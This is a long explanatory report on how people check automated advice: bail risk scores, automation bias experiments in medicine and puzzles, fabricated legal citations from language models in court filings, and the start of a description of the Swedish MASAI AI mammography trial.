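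A young man may be more likely to reoffend but also less to blame for what he did, so a judge who is lenient with him isn't necessarily misjudging his risk. Other departures from the score are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Virginia judges also departed from it to give Black defendants longer sentences. A simulation suggested that following the score strictly would have put fewer people in prison but led to slightly more reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the study's warning that an algorithm designed to reduce bias in scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

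*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, compared bail judges who overruled a risk score with the score alone. It made the comparison at each judge's own release rate, because a judge who jails more people will see less misconduct without being better at predicting it. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, both groups used information that the score lacked. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicted little.

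The sample had only 62 judges, so the explanation is tentative, but it suggests that human discretion can improve on a score, though an average judge's may not. Judges in these field studies often overruled the scores, so there is little sign of automation bias, but many of the overrides made decisions worse.

### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a broader objection. It uses "predictive optimization" to mean systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Developers defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper examines eight examples, including COMPAS, and argues that they fail by those standards for reasons that redesign cannot easily remove. Most of its seven objections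 also apply to a judge's own predictions.

| Objection | Applied to a bail score | Applied to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The score does not estimate whether bail would help | Judges seldom know this either |
| The measured outcome differs from the one that matters | Records show arrests, which are not the same as crimes | Judges also learn about crimes mainly through arrests |
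| The training data may not match the place of use | The PSA has the same weights in every county | A judge's experience also comes from past cases |
| People's futures are hard to predict | The AUC is often about 0.7 | People given the same facts have done no better |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly labelled more Black defendants high-risk | Experiments and court records show bias among judges |
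| People cannot easily contest the result | A defendant cannot argue with the weight given to his age | A lawyer can argue with a judge at a hearing |
| People may change their behaviour to suit the system | There is little scope for this, since the PSA uses age and past records | Defendants can dress and speak to impress a judge |

The reply is strongest on the limits of prediction. A missed bus or a lost phone may keep someone from reaching court, and neither a judge nor a program can foresee that from the case file. Replacing the program with a judge doesn't remove this uncertainty and may make decisions less consistent. Unaided judges also aren't an unbiased baseline for comparison.

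The PSA gives defendants less opportunity to contest a decision. A judge at a hearing can listen to the defendant's lawyer and give reasons, although these may not be the real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but almost always followed the prosecutor's recommendation. In Utah, where the judge decided from a file, the defendant could not argue with the judge at that stage either. A flaw in the PSA, such as giving too much weight to an old missed hearing, would also affect every court that uses it, whereas one judge's bad habit affects one courtroom.

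Wang and colleagues would make developers show that such a system does no harm before anyone uses it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly proposes questions for deciding whether a prediction task is legitimate. Judges also predict badly, so it would be fair to ask for evidence about them too, as Dane County did by comparing hearings with and without the score. The poor predictions of both are also a reason to look for measures that need no prediction, such as reminding every defendant of the hearing date.

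## Experiments on people who check automated advice

American bail judges often overruled risk scores, but many of their overrides made decisions worse. Institutions still answer doubts about a system by pointing out that a person checks its output, and European law now requires human oversight of some systems. In the housing office example, the check was worthwhile only if the clerk caught most of the program's errors and rejected few of its correct answers. Researchers have measured how well people do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

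### Puzzles with a chatbot set to be wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe three preregistered experiments, for which they recorded their hypotheses in advance. The 1,372 participants completed 9,593 trials, each consisting of one person's answer to one puzzle.

Each participant got seven puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people say that the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short and confident explanation.

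In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked without it. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. On those puzzles, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give, and people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. So some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem. The figures below cover all the puzzles, whether or not the participant opened the chatbot.

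| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, without bonus and feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the wrong advice had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on those where they did. That is a large effect, but much smaller than one would expect from the 79.8% figure.

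The chatbot also made people more confident. People who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But with the limit, rejecting wrong advice led to the right answer less often. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of the trials where they had consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong. Similarly, a clerk with forty files to finish by five o'clock may suspect that an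 answer is wrong but not have time to work out the right one.

In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without the bonus and feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

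The table is less encouraging. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points even without the chatbot, so people seem to have worked harder on every puzzle. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 11.7 points for the other group. The difference may be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback. Few offices could give such feedback, because an office that immediately knew the right answer wouldn't need the program or the clerk.

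If the housing clerk performed like the participants in the first experiment, who caught 20% of the program's errors and rejected 7% of its correct answers, the expected cost per decision would rise from 5 with the program alone to about 14. The expected cost for a person working without the program is 8. Most of the increase would come from her overturning correct answers. The puzzles were designed to mislead people, so a trained clerk with a file should do better, but an office would have to measure how much better.

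### Radiologists and family doctors

Professional training protects people less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40.

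Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram. The least experienced chose the correct category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, and for about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

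These figures compare how the radiologists did with correct and incorrect advice, but don't show how they would have done with none, so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

An eye-tracking study suggests one way the harm happens. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also looked less often and for less time. If they never looked properly at the tumour, asking them afterwards whether they agreed with the AI would not have helped.

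Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. He cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, which cannot show how large or lasting the effect is.

A more recent randomised experiment measured how often doctors would have made the AI's mistake unaided, which the mammography study did not measure. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic program listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some.

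When the program's leading diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where the doctor could not. Seeing the program's diagnosis can therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference was not statistically significant. Without the consultations where the diagnosis was hidden, researchers might have attributed the full 55.8% to automation bias.

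The program seems to have helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the program and 62.3% without it. Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using other reference tools, which probably made the program look more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the program.

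### People who reject good advice

People also refuse advice that would help them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well business school students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both, and some watched neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's.

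Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person, and choosing the less accurate forecaster cost them money. They had seen the model make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

Differences in what participants knew and how they chose help explain why some experiments found aversion and others found over-reliance. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model's errors before they chose. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, nobody told participants when the chatbot had been wrong, and its answers came with a plausible explanation. Dietvorst's participants also picked one forecaster for a whole series of forecasts, while chatbot users accepted or rejected one answer at a time. Individuals also varied in how often they sought advice, and 170 of the 485 participants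 in the second chatbot experiment consulted it once or not at all.

The same person can also move between accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 diagnostic problems and a simulated assistant that was right about 71% of the time. After each problem, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The analysis covered only problems where the doctor initially disagreed with the assistant. When the assistant was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis in 26% of cases, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When it was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis in 68% of cases, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

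Raising trust makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong. To rely on advice appropriately, they must accept right advice more often than wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants accepted right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, a gap of only 13 points. If a manager tells staff to trust a program less, they will accept less wrong advice but probably also reject more right advice, so their decisions may not improve.

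### When a person and a program beat the better of the two

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people working with AI to people and AI working alone in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

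The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something, such as a piece of writing, looked more promising. The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In an experiment on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. The people classifying birds knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong, whereas those reading hotel reviews often overruled it when it was right.

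Shaw and Nave's figures can show how narrow the range for a successful combination may be. Suppose the chatbot is right in a share *r* of puzzles, and people treat it as they did in the first experiment. The percentages of correct answers are then:

- the person alone: 45.8
- the chatbot alone: 100*r*
- the two together: 71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) = 31.5 + 39.5*r*

A person and the chatbot together do better than the person alone if the chatbot is right more than 36% of the time, but better than the chatbot alone only if it is right less than 52% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would score 69%, far better than without it but 26 points worse than the chatbot alone. People would probably consult a better chatbot more often, which would reduce that gap.

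Newer medical studies show the same pattern. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would have scored higher if they had followed it more often, so their problem was mainly under-reliance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers.

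Such results do not show that a hospital could dispense with doctors, because the model received cases that someone had already written up.

Assistance has worked better in detection. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software highlighted possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. This task may suit human checking because a doctor can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a growth is there.

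### Error rates in the laboratory and at work

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it is from many real tools. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The error rate matters because following advice that is usually right can be rational.

Suppose the housing clerk judges 80% of applications correctly and the program 95%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 applications, only the program will be right in 19, and only the clerk in 4. The program is therefore right in 19 of their 23 disagreements, or 83%. Unless the clerk can tell from the file which cases are the exceptions, she does best by always accepting the program's answer. If the program were right only half the time, it would be right in just 20% of their disagreements, and always accepting its answer would be a mistake.

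Shaw and Nave accept that such deference is "not inherently irrational". Even in their first experiment, where the chatbot was wrong half the time, people averaged 51% correct with it and 46% without it. Over-reliance lowered their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but they still did better overall with it.

This justifies the clerk's deference, but not the office's decision to pay her to check the program. If she is right to defer every time, she catches none of the program's errors. Her check is useful only if she has information that the program lacks.

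Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Someone who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has less reason to stay alert than someone who has seen a program fail every other time, and may stop looking. Laboratory experiments could therefore exaggerate how many errors people encounter at work but underestimate the share they miss.

A fair test would keep the program's own errors at their natural rate and use people who already do the job, working with their usual workload and records. It would compare people alone, the program alone and the two together, and measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues came close in one respect by keeping GPT-4's real mistakes instead of planting any.

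Measuring how often checkers catch a program's errors takes many cases because errors are rare. If a program is wrong in 1% of cases, 10,000 checked cases will contain about 100 errors. An estimate that the checkers caught half of them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Planting a small number of errors in routine work would require fewer cases. Researchers could vary the number of planted errors and correct them before they affected anybody.

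The test should also run for months, since checkers may lose their skills over time. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, the doctors became worse at the unaided judgement that checking depends on.

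### Remedies and their measured effects

Dratsch has suggested several ways to reduce automation bias, according to RSNA, a North American society of radiologists. They include showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Experiments have tested versions of the first two.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested confidence scores by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. Ten of the suggestions were right. On the eight puzzles where the label was helpful (high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. On the seven puzzles where the label was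 misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but they matched the truth every time, which ordinary calibration does not require. The 20-point gain is therefore probably larger than an ordinary calibrated confidence score could produce. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison.

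The risk from bad scores is clearer. Only 8 of the 15 high and low labels matched the truth, little better than chance. People still accepted wrong suggestions more readily when the label was high and rejected right ones when it was low. An office should check a program's confidence figures against past decisions before showing them to its clerks.

Explanations had mixed effects in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no help from GPT-4, and the others saw its diagnosis in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct.

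| Format | When the diagnosis was right | When the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, the figures measure agreement with the top diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may seem complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

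Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without the model. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but the table gives little support for this, since these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% compared with 75%. In the cases where its output was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Better advice, and greater willingness to accept it when it was right, may explain much of the gain.

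Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted the explanation to the user's trust. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the assistant added reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. When trust was below 5, the assistant gave reasons in favour of its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing the same explanations every time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse.

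The researchers also tested pauses with people answering science questions. Making users with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. Showing users with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. The method also depends on knowing how much a person trusts the assistant at each moment. Participants reported this after every question, and the researchers could not predict it accurately from behaviour alone.

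Another common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Earlier experiments had found that this reduced over-reliance or agreement with the AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested it by asking 300 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Answering first increased over-reliance, so an office can't assume that requiring it will help its own staff without trying it.

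Confidence scores, pauses and explanations give the checker no new evidence about the case. The housing clerk could more easily catch an error if she could compare "not eligible" with the applicant's payslips and the rule the program applied. Checking whether a case cited by a chatbot exists takes even less judgement, since a lawyer can look it up, though many have not done so.

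## Fabricated citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Since 2023, courts in many countries have found briefs citing decisions that do not exist, because somebody copied the citations from a language model without checking them. People in the experiments on automated advice often had no sure way to tell whether the advice was right, but a lawyer can usually find out within a minute whether a case exists, and professional rules require her to check.

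### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, from patterns in its training data. It doesn't look anything up unless its developers connect it to a search tool. One brief in an asylum case cited "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962 (9th Cir. 2013)", a case that does not exist, as the Ninth Circuit established in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Every part of the citation is plausible. The numbers give a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions, and the brackets give the court and year. Immigration appeals of this kind name the US attorney general as the opposing party, and in 2013 that was Eric Holder.

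Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such cases, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always have the same format, which a model can easily follow. A 2024 study described by Law360 Canada found that models often failed to correct a user's mistaken legal assumptions. A lawyer who asks for cases supporting a conclusion may therefore get some even if the law is against her.

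Checking a citation means opening the volume at the page given. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (Northern District of Alabama, 2025), a citation to a supposed ruling on questioning a prisoner led to a case about an injury at sea.

Legal research tools are designed to prevent fabricated citations by searching a database of real decisions and giving the model the text they find. The model can still misquote or misdescribe that text, and a lawyer has to read the decision to catch the error.

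### Mata v. Avianca and United States v. Farris

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) counts seven nonexistent cases in their brief. One listed a real judge among those who supposedly decided it. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) reports that the judge found they had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

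The Straits Times reports that a Louisiana lawyer also asked the chatbot Claude to correct quotations it had invented, which a law clerk had found in his draft, and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 a judge who had found seven false or misrepresented quotations fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how the errors have changed. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing a sentence increase he received for playing a leading role. The court had appointed Steven Howe, a lawyer with a clean 40-year record, to represent him at public expense. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the case to CoCounsel, an AI program from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the program wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours before filing it, and he prepared his reply brief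 the same way.

The judges grew suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then looked up three of the quotations.

| What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| The commentary on the sentencing guidelines says that merely knowing of a crime does not make someone a participant | The quotation is not in the commentary |
| In *Washington*, the court reversed a similar increase | The quotation is not in the decision, and the court had upheld the increase |
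| In *Anthony*, the court removed an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone | The quotation is not in the decision. The court removed the increase over a counting method irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant had admitted directing others |

All three sources were real, so a search for invented cases would have found nothing wrong. If Howe had opened *Washington*, he would have seen that he was citing a decision that went against his client.

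Howe admitted that he had not properly checked the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered a new lawyer to write new briefs, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin has compiled a public database of such cases since April 2023, partly from examples others send him. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, with exceptions for some cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. On 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026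 by October. Many entries record only a warning, and Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 lawyer cases.

These figures are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. If American lawyers made 100,000 AI-assisted filings in 2026 and courts caught every bad one, the 361 cases would mean an error rate of about 0.4%. If lawyers made two million, the rate would be about 0.02%. If courts caught only one bad filing in ten, both rates would be ten times as high.

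Courts miss some fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) notes that judges do not always mention the false citations they find. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers answered the brief without flagging its two invented cases. The law firm Steptoe describes a Mississippi dispute in which both sides filed invented citations.

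The recent trend is also hard to interpret. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters. Lawyers may be checking more or using better tools, but judges may also have stopped writing about the error because it no longer surprises them.

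Judges have made the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Senate Judiciary Committee Chair Chuck Grassley criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. An invented case may do more harm in a ruling than in a brief, because the ruling binds the parties and later lawyers may cite it in good faith.

### Error rates of legal research tools

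Unlike the database, tests can measure how often chatbots give false answers, because the researchers know how many questions they asked. In the 2024 study that Law360 Canada describes, the general chatbot ChatGPT 3.5 gave false answers to 69% of legal questions and Llama 2 to 88%, though both models are now long out of date.

Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools sold to lawyers in a study that first appeared in 2024. The tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their results does not measure how much the legal databases helped. The Stanford figures also count answers that cite a real case but misstate the law or the case, so they are not the share of citations that were invented.

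Those products have changed since, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to the tools lawyers use now. The Ninth Circuit thought that newer models invent fewer cases but still often misdescribe real ones. *Farris* shows that a tool from a leading legal publisher could still produce such errors, though one case can't show how often this happens. Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 cases that name a product made for the profession, out of 587 American cases involving lawyers, but most entries do not identify the tool.

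beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises Charlotin's review of suppliers' marketing, which found that most had overstated how well they dealt with hallucinations and had later backed away from those claims, at least implicitly.

### Why lawyers did not check

When a program drafts a brief, checking the citations uses up much of the time saved. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to research and write a brief that cites 20 cases, and a program can draft it in one. Confirming that each case exists takes a minute, or 20 minutes in total. Reading the relevant parts of each case takes 15 minutes, or five hours in total. If she reads them all, she saves four hours instead of nine. This may explain why a busy lawyer skips the reading, but it doesn't explain well why she would skip the 20-minute check that the cases exist.

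Good results in the past can make even a short check seem unnecessary. "AI is just too good — but not perfect," Charlotin says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). If a tool gets 1% of citations wrong, and its errors are independent, a lawyer who checks her first 30 has a 74% chance of finding no mistake. She might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. But a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and one may be enough to get her into trouble. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, in which counsel argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still fined him $5,000 for the fakes.

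Lawyers also assume that a colleague has checked the citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, William Cranford of the firm Butler Snow drafted two motions for a former head of Alabama's prisons and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. He told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors had added. The opposing lawyers, who represented a prisoner, discovered that the citations were false.

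The firm in *LNU v. Blanche* had even more people who could have caught the error. Law graduates without a licence wrote its briefs. The firm banned them from using AI and required them to check their own citations. Mike Sethi reviewed and signed the brief, and his colleague William Rounds argued the case, but no licensed lawyer had read the decisions the brief cited. Because the writers were required to check the citations, the lawyers had a reason not to check them again. The court fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, mainly because they kept blaming typing errors.

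These explanations come from people trying to avoid punishment, and lawyers who check their citations do not appear in sanctions orders. The orders can show how checks failed in particular offices, but not which cause is most common. The lawyers' accounts are at least believable, because people in laboratory experiments on automation bias often accepted wrong advice from a chatbot.

### Whether discipline and software can solve the problem

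Many judges regard fabricated citations as a failure of discipline by the user. The Ninth Circuit wrote that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, whether they or a machine made the error. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify that they had either not used AI or checked its output, but decided that existing rules were enough. On this view, lawyers may use a language model's output if they check it as they would a careless junior's work. Software can now do part of the checking, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references.

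This is right about who is responsible, but it assumes that professionals will follow the rules. Butler Snow had written AI policies and an AI committee (Artigliere, 2025, *When AI Policies Fail*), and Reeves knew he was breaking the firm's rules. The judge thought the usual reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter lawyers, so she removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, which she thought had acted reasonably.

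The judge also wrote that a sanction should make misusing AI unprofitable. Vaquill puts the median penalty at $3,000 among the American lawyer cases that record a sum. If the lawyer in the example values her time at $300 an hour, five hours of reading cost her $1,500. Financially, the reading would be worthwhile only if skipping it carried more than a 50% chance of a $3,000 penalty. Suspension or the loss of a client would cost her much more, which is probably why the judge chose a harsher sanction than a fine.

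Checking citations with software depends less on anybody's conscience, since a court could run the software on every brief as it arrives. Legal Reader reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% cited nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% misrepresented real cases. A program with access to every published decision could in principle catch the invented cases and the false quotations, or 73% of the errors. That would be a large improvement, especially for people without a lawyer.

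A case cited for something it does not support is much harder to catch. In *Farris*, software that compared quotations with their sources would have flagged all three passages. If the brief had paraphrased *Washington* without quotation marks, the software would have missed the false claim that the court had reversed the increase. A language model could compare the claim with the decision, but it would also make mistakes, and someone would have to measure how often. The Ninth Circuit warned that misrepresented cases may prove more dangerous than invented ones in the long run, because the errors can look like ordinary bad legal reasoning.

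Lawyers who replace invented cases with real ones may still cite cases that don't support their point. After Rounds noticed the problem in *LNU v. Blanche*, Sethi asked the court to replace "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. Both replacements are real, but neither supported the main point the brief cited it for. A program that only checked whether cases exist would have rejected the original brief and accepted the correction.

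The Sixth Circuit already suspected Howe when it made him supply a copy of every authority he had cited. Courts could ask for such copies with every brief, with the relevant passages marked. The lawyer would have to open each decision to mark it, and opposing counsel could compare the passage with the claim in a minute or two.

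## The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden began by measuring the performance of software that helps radiologists read mammograms, whereas lawyers took up language models before anybody had measured how often the models invent cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to have their mammograms read with or without the software, then followed them for two years. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Allegretto describes the trial, known as MASAI, as the first completed randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

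### Double reading and interval cancers

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, in case one misses a tumour. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

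Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers screening finds. Some grew after the mammogram, and others were already visible on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in 31% of them.

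The number of interval cancers is a better test of a screening method than the number of cancers it detects. Suppose a new method finds ten extra cancers. If all ten would have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers fall by ten and ten women start treatment earlier. If all ten were growing too slowly ever to cause harm, interval cancers stay the same and ten women get treatment they did not need.

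Experience with earlier screening technology is a reason for caution. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but that nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. Older detection software increased false positives, and in one study it did not increase the detection of invasive cancers, which can spread.

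### How the trial worked

After a radiographer took each woman's mammogram, the computer archive that stores the images randomly assigned her to one of two groups. Only 172 women, or 0.2%, opted out. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, Transpara 1.7.0, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

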